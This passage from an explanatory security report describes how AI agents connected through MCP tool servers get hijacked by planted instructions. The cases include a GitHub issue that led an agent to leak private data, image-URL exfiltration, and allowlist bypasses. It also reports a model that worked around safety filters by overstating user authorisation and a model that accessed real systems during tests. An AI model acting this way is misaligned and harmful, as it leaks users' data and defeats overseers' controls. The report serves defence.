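| All three in one conversation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With all three connected, a stranger's enquiry can lead the model to open a customer record and post its contents where clients can read them. No single operator can see the problem, because each tool server receives only its own calls. Willison argues that MCP makes such combinations more likely by encouraging users to mix tools from different sources.

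If a company approves ten servers, its employees can choose 120 sets of three, which would be impractical to review individually. The company can more easily record which of the three conditions each server meets, then check whether the servers active in one conversation collectively meet all three.

The third column is the hardest to fill in correctly, because a tool can send data out without having "send" in its name. A web address can contain data, so any tool that requests a page or loads an image can deliver that data to whoever runs the site. Willison describes a September 2025 case involving Notion, a service for shared documents. Invisible text in a PDF led its AI agent to put a list of clients into a web address and pass the address to its search tool, which most people would probably class as a tool for reading.

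Willison advises removing at least one condition, and the way to send data out is usually the easiest to remove. OpenAI took this approach in June 2026 with ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which limits outgoing network requests. The mode does not stop planted text from reaching the model or distorting an answer. OpenAI's head of security said the mode was not meant for everyone because it makes the product less useful.

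Theft requires all three conditions, but sabotage requires only untrusted content and a tool that can make changes. A planted instruction could make the model delete messages or add a false note to Acme's record even if no data could leave the company.

### The GitHub demonstration of May 2025

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) showed all three conditions in a single tool server. The researchers set up a GitHub account with a public repository for a simple game and several private ones for personal projects. Anyone on GitHub could open an issue in the public repository, so the researchers posted one with instructions for an AI agent.

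The account owner then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the public repository's open issues. The model read the planted issue and copied information from the private repositories into a pull request, a proposed code change, in the public one. The pull request revealed the names of private projects, the owner's plan to move to South America and the owner's salary.

The attack relied on one connection that could read private repositories and write to a public one. GitHub's `repo` scope permits both. Claude Desktop by default asked users to approve each tool call, so an attentive user could have stopped the leak. But Invariant Labs noted that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking.

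GitHub has since added three protections to its server:

| Protection | On by default? | Would it have stopped this leak? |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking calls that contain passwords or keys (August 2025) | Yes, in public repositories | No, because a salary is not a password or key |
| Removing invisible text from issues and pull requests (December 2025) | Yes | Only if the attacker had made the instructions invisible |
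| Lockdown mode, which hides public posts by people who cannot change the code (December 2025) | No | Probably, because an outsider would have written the issue |

When GitHub released the first protection, it acknowledged that other kinds of data could still leak. The second protection, as GitHub describes it, removes characters and formatting that a person reading the page would not see, so it does not block instructions written in visible text.

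Lockdown mode is the strongest of the three, but it also removes useful content. GitHub recommends turning it off for jobs such as sorting new issues or detecting spam, because the assistant has to read strangers' text to do them, so those jobs need some other protection.

Lockdown mode itself had a flaw. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-48529 Detail*, versions of GitHub's server from 0.22.0 until 1.1.2 shared one cache among everyone who used the server over the web. The server therefore ran every user's lockdown queries with the access of whoever had logged in first.

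Invariant Labs argued that GitHub could not solve the problem alone, because the fault lay in how the whole system was set up, not in the server's code. Lockdown mode shows that a server can do more than this suggests, but GitHub's server cannot detect whether the same assistant has just read a hostile email through another company's server. Invariant Labs recommended limiting the assistant to the repositories it needs and adding a rule that blocks calls to a second repository in the same session.

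### Mail, files and customer records

In September 2025, researchers at Noma Security showed that an outsider could attack Salesforce's customer-records service through a public enquiry form, according to Willison. The database stored the text they submitted as an ordinary sales lead. When an employee asked Salesforce's AI agent about that lead, the agent collected the email addresses of other leads and put them into the web address of an image. Salesforce allowed images only from approved domains, but one of them had expired, and the researchers had registered it.

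In a May 2026 case, Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's AI agent for office work, could email its own user without approval, and the email could contain an image stored on an attacker's site. When the user opened the email, her mail program requested the image and sent the attacker any data the agent had put in the image's address. That data could include links that let anyone download files from OneDrive, Microsoft's file-storage service, without logging in.

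Microsoft both made the agent and ran the file storage. Using a SaaS provider's own tools avoids trusting another company with a token, but it does not protect against hidden instructions.

In January 2026, the security company PromptArmor found another way around a list of approved destinations. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent that works with a user's files, could by default contact only certain domains, including Anthropic's own. PromptArmor planted instructions that gave the agent the key to an attacker's Anthropic account, and the agent uploaded the user's files to that account. Any list that approves a whole company has this weakness if an attacker can open an account there. For example, an assistant that may write only to one file-storage service can still write to an attacker's folder on that service.

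These cases come from people testing for weaknesses. They are good evidence that the attacks work against large companies' products, but they do not show how often criminals use them.

### How often attacks succeed

Attack success rates depend heavily on the setting and on how many times the attacker may try. Anthropic publishes rates broken down in this way, so most of the detailed figures are for its Claude models. Those below come from VentureBeat, from Digital Applied (2026), from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and from a test that Willison discusses:

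| Model in 2026 | Setting | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding, in a restricted environment | 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | Up to 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | Up to 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
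| Fable 5 | Coding | Attacker who adapts to failures, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| Opus 5 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Using a web browser | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code | 720 attempts across 72 scenarios | 0% |

A single attack success rate for a model means little because the rate depends on the setting. No attack on Opus 4.6 worked in one setting, but most attackers would eventually have succeeded in another.

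Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success, but by less than they would if each attempt were independent. If each attempt against Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance, an attacker would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. The measured rate was 78.6% after 200 attempts, so the model probably resists some attacks however often the attacker repeats them.

The zero in the last row is also consistent with a small risk. If the true success rate were 0.4%, 720 independent attempts would still have about a 6% chance of producing no successes. At that rate, an attacker who didn't need access to a particular mailbox could send one message to each of 10,000 assistants and succeed about 40 times.

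None of these tests reproduces the Acme example, in which an assistant works in mail and customer records through tool servers. The coding results are encouraging for that case because both kinds of assistant make tool calls. But a coding assistant mostly reads code and documentation, while a mail assistant reads requests from strangers and should take many of them seriously.

For tool servers specifically, Dhamsania (2026) reports in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, measured a 78.3% attack success rate with five MCP servers connected to one agent. This rate cannot be compared with those above without knowing the model, the type of attacker and the number of attempts. It fits Willison's argument about combining servers, but it is weak evidence of the current risk.

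### Damage from a model's own mistakes

An assistant can also cause harm when nobody is attacking it. If the account manager asks it to clear out old newsletters, it might delete client messages that look similar. It might also add the Acme note to the record of another company with nearly the same name. Mistakes like these require only a misunderstanding and a tool that can change data.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports signs of a related problem, which Anthropic found when it monitored its own staff's use of the model. The model sometimes worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, in some cases by overstating what the user had authorised. It did this to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own. These cases, together with a few in which the model started helper agents without permission checks, made up less than 0.01% of the monitored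 responses. At that rate, a company whose assistants produce 100,000 responses a day would see fewer than ten such cases a day.

The consequences can reach other organisations. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems. A hacking test encourages break-ins far more than a request to summarise mail does, so these incidents are a poor guide to how often an office assistant will go wrong. But they show that a model can go beyond its assigned task and affect people who never agreed to take part.

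A mistake is usually less harmful than an attack that uses the same permission, because an attacker would look for the most valuable record, while a model acting in error might open any of them. But mistakes can also affect companies that no attacker would target.

### Will better models solve the problem?

Injection success rates have fallen quickly, which is the strongest reason for optimism. On Gray Swan's general test, the success rate after 15 attempts dropped from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, according to The Decoder. In coding tests with an attacker who adapts, Digital Applied reports 2.09% for Opus 4.8 and 0.41% for Fable 5. The newer Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) adds that the model is much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to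 reverse.

If this continues, an attack that once took ten emails might take thousands, and many attackers would give up. A company that can choose its model therefore has good reason to choose a resistant one.

Some Anthropic staff go further, and one suggested that the test with 720 failed attacks amounted to "defeating the lethal trifecta". Anthropic commissioned the test from Trajectory Labs, which tried the attacks on Claude Code in auto mode, a setting that lets it run tools without asking the user each time. Willison wanted more independent confirmation.

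Some contrary evidence came after auto mode became the default on most plans in mid-August. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had taken over the assistant by having it summarise a web page. One success does not make the test wrong, since Rehberger could use methods that the 72 scenarios did not cover, but real attackers can use such methods too.

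Many users will not have the model most resistant to hidden instructions. Claude Haiku 5.5, a budget model released in October 2026, matched Anthropic's larger models in some injection tests. But Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. It is also fast and cheap, and Asana found that it cut task completion time by more than 30% when it tried the model in its own AI agents. Users of such products may not know which model reads their data, and a tool server's operator usually cannot choose which models its users' assistants run.

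Some harmful instructions also look just like legitimate ones. Suppose an email from Acme's buyer asks the account manager to send future invoices to a new address. The assistant should update the record if the buyer wrote the email, but not if a thief has taken over the buyer's mailbox. The text might be identical in both cases, so even an assistant that reads perfectly would need other information, such as a phone call to the buyer, to tell them apart.

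OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Permissions should therefore limit the damage from attacks that succeed even with a good model, and from stolen tokens, which a thief can use without any model.

### What narrower permissions would have prevented

How much a narrower permission helps depends on whether the user's task needs the same access as the attack or mistake:

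| Harm | Narrower permission | Harm that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Private GitHub data appears in a public pull request | Access to the public repository only | Unwanted changes to that repository |
| The assistant sends Birch's prices to a stranger | Access to Acme's record only | Disclosure of Acme's prices |
| OneDrive files leak through an email to the user | Access to one folder only | Disclosure of the files in that folder |
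| The assistant deletes client mail by mistake | No permission to delete | A wrong or incomplete summary |
| The assistant adds a false note to Acme's record | None that still allows the task | The false note |

The GitHub case shows most clearly how least privilege could have prevented a theft. The owner asked about a public repository, and the task required no private data. If the connection had been limited to that repository, the attacker would have had no private data to steal, even with the same model and the same planted issue.

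Narrower access would have limited the OneDrive leak but not prevented it. The agent needs to read some files to be useful, and the attacker could have stolen those. Blocking outside images in the agent's messages would have closed that route without reducing the agent's access to files, so narrowing permissions is not always the best way to fix a leak.

Removing `mail:send` would stop the assistant from emailing Birch's prices, but it could still write them in a note on Acme's record. If Acme's staff could see the notes through a customer portal, the assistant could use `notes:add` to send data out, which isn't obvious from the permission's name.

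Writing the false note requires the same scope as writing the note she asked for, so preventing it requires a limit on that one operation or a check on the note's contents and the source of its text.

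## Whose identity the tool server uses

When someone finds the false note on Acme's record, the account manager's company will check the customer-records service's log to see who wrote it. The name in the log depends on whose identity the tool server used. The server can act as the account manager, use its own account, or act on her behalf while identifying itself as the program doing the work. This choice also determines whose rights the SaaS provider checks and what happens to the server's access when she leaves the company.

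### Acting as the user, as itself or for the user

| | Acts as the user | Uses its own service account | Acts for the user as a named actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the provider can enforce | The user's rights and the token's scopes | The service account's rights, which are the same for every user | The user's rights, the token's scopes and separate rules for the tool server |
| What the log can show | The user, and perhaps the application | The service account | The user and the tool server |
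| What happens when the employee leaves | Access ends once the provider disables her account and rejects her tokens | Nothing changes at the provider | Access ends as it does when the server acts as her |

When a tool server holds an upstream token from the account manager's own login, the setup is close to the first arrangement. The provider applies her rights, so the tool server can't open a record that she can't open. The provider also knows which application received the token and may log its name. But if several assistants share the tool server's client ID, the log may not show which one made the call.

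A service account belongs to a program rather than a person. Suppose a trainee may open 50 customer records, while the tool server's service account may open all 5,000. The provider can't apply the trainee's limit because every request comes from the service account. If the tool server doesn't enforce the limit either, the trainee's assistant can open the other 4,950 records. This is an example of the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them.

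Service accounts also make departures harder to handle. The company may close the account manager's own account on her last day, but the service account keeps working. If the tool server still accepts her server token, she can still reach the customer records, possibly with more rights than she had as an employee. The company has to revoke her access at the tool server, which another company may run.

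A service account suits work that doesn't belong to any one person, such as a nightly count of new customers. That job shouldn't stop because the person who set it up has left. It also needs very few rights, so the company can give the account read access to one report and nothing else.

### How a tool server trades one token for another

To name both the user and the tool server, a token has to carry two identities. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, set out a standard way to get such a token, which developers also know by its number, RFC 8693. For the note in the Acme example, the exchange would work like this:

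1. The assistant calls the tool server with its server token, which covers `mail:read` and `notes:add`.
2. The tool server sends that token to an authorization server as the subject token, which identifies the person it is acting for. It adds an actor token, which identifies the tool server itself, and asks for a new token that covers only `notes:add` at the customer-records service.
3. The authorization server checks both tokens and decides whether this tool server may act for this user. The subject token can help by naming an approved actor in a field called `may_act`.
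4. The authorization server issues the new token, and the tool server presents it to the customer-records service.

The contents of the new token might look like this, with invented values:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.records.example",
  "aud": "https://api.records.example",
  "sub": "account-manager-17",
  "act": { "sub": "https://tools.example.com/mcp" },
  "scope": "notes:add",
  "iat": 1796461200,
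  "exp": 1796461500
}
```

The token's subject (`sub`) is the account manager, and its actor (`act`) is the tool server. Its audience (`aud`) is the customer-records service, so it passes the audience check that a forwarded server token should fail. It expires 300 seconds after the authorization server issues it. The token isn't limited to Acme, because `notes:add` covers all 5,000 records and an exchange can narrow access only as far as the provider's scopes allow.

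A tool server can also ask for too much access in one exchange. If it requests two scopes for two services, it is asking for both scopes at both services, when the task may need only to read from one and add notes to the other. A separate exchange for each service would limit it to those two permissions.

Token exchange can greatly reduce what a thief finds in the operator's database, because the tool server can get a new token for each task instead of storing a refresh token for every user. Suppose 1,000 people each run one task during an eight-hour day, and each exchanged token lasts five minutes. On average, about ten tokens would be valid at any moment, whereas someone who stole stored refresh tokens could access all 1,000 accounts. An intruder who stayed inside the server could still collect new tokens as requests arrived.

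The standard lets an authorization server skip checking which program is making the request, which can weaken the arrangement. Without that check, anyone who steals a subject token may be able to trade it for tokens that work elsewhere. Another weakness is that the exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If the account manager revokes the server token at 9:01, a token that the tool server obtained at 9:00 may still work until 9:05, unless the authorization server has its own way of passing on the revocation.

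### Impersonation and delegation

The `act` field makes the example token express delegation, in which the tool server keeps its own identity and acts as the account manager's representative. Without the field, the token would allow impersonation. The customer-records service would treat the tool server as the account manager because it could not distinguish the two by the token's subject.

Impersonation can be as narrow as delegation. Jones and colleagues note that the authorization server can limit it by scope or time, or to a single use. Adding an actor therefore doesn't reduce what a token permits, but it lets the provider use the actor's identity in its rules and logs. A provider could, for example, let the account manager export customer records herself but refuse the same request when the actor is a tool server.

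The difference matters most after something goes wrong. If the account manager edits 30 records in a week and her assistant edits 200, a log that records only the user attributes all 230 edits to her. The company might blame her for the false note, and it would have to review every edit to find other false notes. If the log also recorded the actor, the company could see that the assistant made 200 of the edits and review only those.

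But under the standard, each authorization server decides whether to issue a token with two identities, and a provider can accept such a token without recording the actor. Existing standards also lack a consistent way to represent delegation across different kinds of token, as McGuinness (2026) points out in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an April 2026 draft that tries to supply one.

A more basic obstacle is trust between companies. The authorization server in step 3 has to trust whoever issued the subject token. A company can easily arrange this trust among its own services, but a large SaaS provider may have no relationship with the small company that runs a tool server. The two may still share a customer whose login service they both trust.

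### How a company's identity provider can replace the consent screen

An identity provider, such as Okta or Microsoft's Entra ID, is the service where employees log in once to reach their work applications. It usually controls who can open each application, but when one application requests access to another through ordinary OAuth, the request goes directly between them and isn't visible to the identity provider.

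Cross App Access puts the identity provider in the middle. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, define the credential that makes this possible, and Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* applies it to tool servers. The account manager's assistant would connect in four steps:

1. She logs in to the assistant through her company's identity provider, which gives the assistant a signed statement of who she is.
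2. The assistant returns the statement to the identity provider and asks for access to a particular tool server. This request is a token exchange.
3. The identity provider applies the company's rules. If they allow the connection, it issues an identity assertion grant, a short-lived signed statement that she may reach this server through this assistant.
4. The assistant presents the grant to the tool server's authorization server and receives a server token.

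The user sees no consent screen for the tool server. The Agentic AI Foundation argues that administrators should decide centrally, and that asking each user for consent is the wrong model for a company, even when the company has approved the connection.

The identity provider controls which employees may connect which assistants to which servers, using rules about groups, roles and the circumstances of the login. It can also remove scopes from a request. The SaaS provider's authorization server then accepts or rejects the grant, can narrow the scopes again, and issues the token. If the assistant requests five scopes, the identity provider might allow three for sales staff, and the SaaS provider's rules might reduce those to two. Neither step can split a coarse scope such as GitHub's `repo` into narrower permissions.

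How much this covers depends on who runs the tool server. If the SaaS provider runs it, the company's rules apply to the whole connection. If a third party runs it, the grant produces only a token for the tool server, and the operator needs a separate upstream token to reach the mail or records. Parecki and colleagues forbid reusing one grant at a second service, so the operator would need a fresh grant from an identity provider that the SaaS provider trusts. Otherwise the upstream token can still come from an ordinary login, with the broad scopes and long life the company was trying to avoid.

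The approach has two more gaps. It is meant for assistants that can keep their own credentials secret, which rules out many programs on a user's machine. Parecki and colleagues direct those programs to the ordinary consent screen. An employee could also still approve an unknown application in the way that led to the Vercel breach, unless an administrator blocks such approvals separately.

### How quickly access ends when someone leaves

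With enterprise-managed authorisation, the company can remove a departing employee in one place. The change applies immediately to new grants, but a server token that an assistant already holds may keep working until it expires. Model Context Protocol nonetheless describes the change as taking effect immediately for all assistants.

The delay could be a full day. In Parecki and colleagues' examples, the grant lasts five minutes and the access token lasts 24 hours. If the account manager's company removed her just after the identity provider issued a grant, her assistant could redeem it almost five minutes later and then hold a token for another 24 hours. With one-hour tokens, the longest delay would be about 65 minutes. Actual lifetimes may differ from these examples, so a company should ask each provider how long its tokens last and whether it can cancel them early.

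Even a day of access is much less than a forgotten refresh token can provide. Parecki and colleagues advise the authorization server not to issue refresh tokens in this flow. When the server token expires, the assistant needs a valid grant to get another, and the identity provider has a new opportunity to refuse one. This repeated check probably benefits most companies more than the removal of consent screens.

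Servers also need to match people to the right accounts. Model Context Protocol advises servers to use the identity provider's permanent identifier for each person and to fall back on email addresses for older accounts. If a company reassigns a former employee's address, matching by email could give the new person access to the former employee's account.

### Standards status and adoption in late 2026

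The MCP extension is further along than the internet standard it relies on. The extension became stable on 18 June 2026, according to MCP Directory's *MCP Enterprise-Managed Authorization, Explained* (2026). The standard, called the identity assertion grant, was still a working-group draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) when Parecki and colleagues issued version 04 in May. Attesto Phoenix's *Identity Assertion grant (ID-JAG / MCP Enterprise-Managed Authorization)*, the documentation for a software library, refers to version 06. The grant builds on a more general draft for carrying identity between separate OAuth systems, and IETF (2026) took final comments on that draft until 11 May.

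Developers can already use the extension. Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion* explains how to do so with the project's official Python kit. But the extension is never active by default, and support varies between assistants. If a company's identity provider, assistant or tool server doesn't support it, employees have to go back to the consent screen. The available kits and libraries show that adoption is possible, but not how many companies have switched the extension on.

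The draft also sets no rules for checking the actor token that an assistant can send with its request, or for including the actor in the grant. Parecki and colleagues warn that an application might pair a real user's token with an unrelated actor's and so overstate what the actor may do. The SaaS provider's log may therefore show only the employee's name, even if the company has adopted enterprise-managed authorisation.

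### When one agent passes work to another

An assistant may divide a task among several agents. In the Acme example, a planning agent could pass the 12 messages to a second agent for summarising and ask a third to add the note. If the planning agent gives both of them its own token, the summarising agent can also add notes, and the note-writing agent can also read the whole mailbox.

Token exchange can give each agent a token with fewer permissions and record the chain of agents that handled the task. The token's `act` field names the current actor and can contain nested `act` fields naming earlier ones. But Jones and colleagues require the receiving service to base its decision only on the user, the current actor and the token's other top-level fields, and to treat earlier actors as information only. A provider that follows the standard therefore can't refuse a request on the grounds that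 an agent it distrusts handled the task earlier in the chain, though an investigator could find that out afterwards.

Each exchange also requires a request to the authorization server. Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, are credentials that the holder can narrow without asking the issuer. They rely on a keyed hash (HMAC), which turns a key and some text into a short value that nobody can produce without the key.

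The issuer starts with a secret key, `k`, and hashes the credential's name. Each restriction, known as a caveat, then goes through the same function, with the previous result as the key:

```text
s0 = HMAC(k,  "credential 81: add notes")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "customer = Acme")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "expires = 09:05")
```

The planning agent receives `s0` from the issuer and can calculate the other two values itself. It gives the note-writing agent the credential's name, both caveats and `s2`. That agent can add a third caveat, but it can't remove the expiry time, because that would require `s1`, which it can't calculate from `s2`. The customer-records service knows `k`, so it can repeat the calculation and check that the result matches `s2`. It also has to check that the request meets both caveats.

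This would reduce the permission from 5,000 records to one, even if the provider had no scope for a single customer. But the customer-records service would have to interpret and enforce "customer = Acme". The planning agent also keeps `s0`, so anyone who broke into it could still add notes to every record.

Macaroons have a weakness when several companies use them, because any service that checks one needs the secret key and could therefore forge credentials, as Prakash (2026) notes in *AIP*. If four services shared a key, a break-in at any one would let the attacker create unrestricted credentials for the other three.

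### The Agent Identity Protocol

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol, published in March 2026, avoids the shared secret by using public-key signatures. Each agent signs its part of the token with its own private key, and a service needs only public keys to check it. The protocol builds on an existing token format called Biscuit. A token starts with a block that sets the overall limits, and each agent that passes on work adds another block with the same limits or narrower ones. One of Prakash's examples has three levels:

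| Who holds the permission | Permitted tools | Spending limit |
|---|---|---|
| Planning agent | All | $5.00 |
| Research agent | Search and browse | $0.50 |
| Temporary helper | Search | $0.10 |

If the research agent tried to let the helper send email, the service would reject the token. The first block also limits how many times agents can pass on the work, and each later block must include the reason for passing it on. The last agent can add a record of the result and its cost, but by default nobody checks that it is accurate.

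The spending limit applies to each token separately, so the total can exceed it. The research agent could create 20 helpers with a limit of $0.50 each, which could together spend $10, twice the limit for the whole chain. Prakash leaves it to the surrounding software to keep a running total.

Prakash tested six kinds of attack, such as widening a scope and using an expired token, 100 times each. The protocol rejected all 600 attempts. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four kinds, but missed passing on work too many times and leaving out the reason, because those tokens contain no rules against either. The comparison therefore shows that the protocol enforces its extra rules, but not that it resists ordinary forgery or theft any better.

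In ten runs with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol accounted for only 2.35 milliseconds of an average total time of about 2.75 seconds. The tests ran on one computer, so they didn't include real network delays. The protocol's first version has no working system for revoking tokens and instead relies on them expiring in less than an hour.

Prakash partly overstates the case against OAuth by claiming that token exchange leaves no record of the original chain. Nested `act` fields can carry that record if the authorization server includes them. The stronger argument for the new protocol is that an agent can narrow its own permissions without contacting a server. This helps only if SaaS providers accept the new tokens, and MCP's authorization rules use ordinary OAuth.

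### A test that assumes the attacker controls the model

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) assumes that an attacker controls everything a model writes, then checks whether the surrounding system can still keep the agent within the permission it received. This standard is useful for SaaS access because it doesn't depend on how well the latest model resists prompt injection.

The paper lists eight requirements. Authority must trace back to a person, shrink or stay the same at each step, and work only for the program that received it. Credentials must be short-lived and revocable, and keys must change regularly. The system must also keep a full record of actions and make its decisions outside the model.

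The researchers applied this list to three frameworks for building agents and to MCP's July 2026 rules. They ran a scripted agent in LangGraph, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the MCP specification. By default, the three frameworks met none of the requirements. MCP fully met the requirement for short-lived credentials and partly met five others. It had no rule for narrowing permission from one agent to the next.

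The MCP scores involve a good deal of judgement. In a second comparison, of nine standards, the researchers rate MCP lower on key rotation and revocation but higher on record-keeping. Their broader conclusion, that no single one of the nine covers the whole list, is easier to accept because several, such as DPoP, were designed for only one job.

Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker, a small program that sits between agents and tools. It issues a narrower token each time one agent passes work to another, ties that token to the receiving agent and checks every call. They compared it with a set-up in which every agent shares one broad token and the model decides what to do:

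| Test | Shared broad token | Broker |
|---|---|---|
| Four kinds of attack, including token theft and a hijacked second agent | All succeeded | All blocked |
| Actions open to a hijacked second agent, out of 8,100 | 8,100 | 1.5 on average |

The broker also resisted 11 attacks on its own design and rejected all 200,000 forged or altered tokens. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, so speed is no reason to leave the check out. The researchers acknowledge that the main burden is running the broker and the identity system behind it.

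The drop from 8,100 actions to 1.5 follows from the test's setup. Second agents received permission for 1.5 actions on average, and the broker limited them to those actions. An agent that needed 500 actions would have been able to take all 500. The result shows that the broker enforced its limits, but it gives no evidence that anyone can choose such tight limits for real office work. A hijacked planning agent could also pass on all the permissions it held.

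The tests also didn't include a live model or a real SaaS account. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same ideas, and they haven't released the broker's code. In one of their tests, an attacker who could present the victim agent's identity as well as its token got through, so an operator has to protect the proof of identity at least as carefully as the tokens.

### Why a traceable action can still be wrong

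A clear identity shows who acted but not whether the action was appropriate. If the log lists the account manager as the user and the tool server as the actor, the entry would look the same whether she requested the note or a message from Acme led the model to write a false one.

The designs in this section don't prevent misuse within the permitted scope, which Prakash leaves outside the protocol. Requiring a reason at each step doesn't prevent it either, because the software checks only that the reason isn't blank. A misled agent could write "adding the client's update" and pass. Dantuluri and Sundi report that their broker blocks a confused deputy, but it can do so only when the attacker wants something outside the agent's task. If the task is to add a note to Acme's record, the broker can't block a false note.

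A separate identity for the tool server is still useful because other controls depend on it. A policy engine, which checks each call against written rules, can treat a person and her assistant differently only if it can tell them apart. The company can also disconnect the tool server without locking the account manager out of her own account. After the false note, the company could list everything the tool server wrote that day and correct the mistakes before a colleague relied on them.

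## Authorising one operation instead of a whole tool

A log that names the tool server helps the company find the false note, but the `notes:add` scope would still allow another one. The scope authorises the whole tool, so it covers any text on any of 5,000 customer records, even though the account manager wanted only one note on one record. Authorising a single operation would permit only the call she wanted, with those specific arguments.

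### Why smaller scopes don't reach a single call

An assistant's access can be much broader than its task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that holds an older GitHub token with the `repo` scope. The token gives the assistant access to roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, on any repository the user can access. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes only two read-only tools.

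Closing this gap requires limits on both actions and items. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) calls these task scoping and resource scoping. An operation-level permission also limits the remaining arguments, such as the amount of a payment or the text of a note.

One scope per customer already made a very long list. In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that dividing up a tool's arguments as well, for example into small and large payments, multiplies the combinations. A tool with four arguments, each divided into five ranges, would need 625 permissions. Even then, none of them could express an amount such as "a quarter of whatever the balance turns out to be".

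### Structured limits in Rich Authorization Requests

OAuth already has a format for more detailed limits. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, define a field called `authorization_details`, which an application can send instead of a list of scopes or alongside one. Their main example is a payment of €123.50 to a named merchant. A request for the note on Acme's record might look like this, with invented values:

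```json
[
  {
    "type": "https://records.example/customer-note",
    "locations": ["https://api.records.example"],
    "actions": ["add"],
    "identifier": "acme",
    "max_notes": 1
  }
]
```

The `type` determines which other fields the request may contain, and the authorization server must reject a type or field it doesn't recognise. The standard suggests `locations`, `actions` and `identifier` for use across many services, but the customer-records service would have to define `max_notes` itself.

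The account manager would see a consent screen for adding one note to Acme's record. If she agreed, the authorization server would make the approved details available to the customer-records service, usually inside the token, and the service would check each call against them. The service would also have to track whether the note had already been added, because the token stays the same after it is used.

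Someone who stole this token could add at most one note to one record. As with scopes, this limits the damage from a break-in at the operator only if the upstream token also carries the details.

Developers have to write these requests carefully because each object permits every combination of the values it lists. An object that lists reading and writing as actions, and contacts and photos as kinds of data, permits all four combinations. An assistant that only needs to read contacts and write photos should send two separate objects, one for each operation.

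The user can also fill in a missing value on the consent screen. If the assistant can't identify Acme's record, it can leave out the identifier and let the account manager pick the record. The authorization server then adds her choice to the approved details. This is safer than letting the model pick, especially when two customers have similar names.

Each service defines its own types and fields, so a general-purpose assistant that has never used this customer-records service cannot know that `max_notes` exists. The draft standard *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes that servers publish descriptions of their types and return a standard error when a request lacks enough detail.

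There is also no standard way to tell whether one detailed request is broader than another. Permission to write includes permission to read at some services but not at others. An authorization server therefore needs its own comparison rules for each type of request before it can safely narrow a permission or decide whether a new request needs fresh consent.

### Values that nobody knows at the start

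Rich Authorization Requests work best when the user knows the important values before the task begins. The account manager knows that the note belongs on Acme's record, but nobody knows its text until the model has read the thread. The request above therefore doesn't restrict the text, and would still allow the false note.

Payments that depend on a balance have the same problem. Suppose a user wants to pay a quarter of her credit card balance, which turns out to be $300. The assistant could look up the balance and then ask her to approve a payment of exactly $300. It could instead ask at the start for permission to pay up to $500, but a misled model could then overpay by $200.

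Asking again for each newly discovered value soon becomes tedious. Sharma and colleagues point out that it amounts to confirming every call in a task with several steps. Of their 100 test tasks, 44 involved at least three calls and 26 at least five.

### How PAuth checks a quarter of a balance

In March 2026, Sharma and colleagues at the University of Washington, Ohio State University and Microsoft Research published PAuth, a system in which the user approves a task instead of a list of permissions. Each server then works out which calls the task should produce and accepts only those calls without further approval from the user.

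In their main example, the user has a Citi credit card and a Chase bank account. She asks her assistant to pay a quarter of the card balance from the bank account if the balance is over $1,000. PAuth handles the request in four steps:

1. **The user signs the task.** Her signature prevents the assistant from changing the text before it reaches Citi and Chase.
2. **Each server derives the calls it should expect.** A language model at the server translates the task into a short program. Ordinary software then extracts the parts that affect that server's own tools. The result is called a slice.
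3. **The assistant fetches the balance.** Citi returns $1,200 in an envelope, which contains the value, a record of the call that produced it and Citi's signature.
4. **Chase checks the payment.** The assistant asks Chase to transfer $300 to Citi and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies the signature, confirms that the balance is over $1,000, divides it by four and compares the answer with the requested amount.

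In simplified form, the slice at Chase looks like this:

```text
let balance = Citi.getBalance(my card)
assert balance > 1000
Chase.transfer(from: my account, to: Citi, amount: balance / 4)
```

A transfer of $300 to Citi matches the authorised operation, so Chase makes it without another prompt. If a hidden instruction leads the assistant to request $301, or to send the $300 to John, the call doesn't match, and Chase asks the user about that exact transfer. This is much easier for her to decide than whether the assistant should be allowed to make transfers in general.

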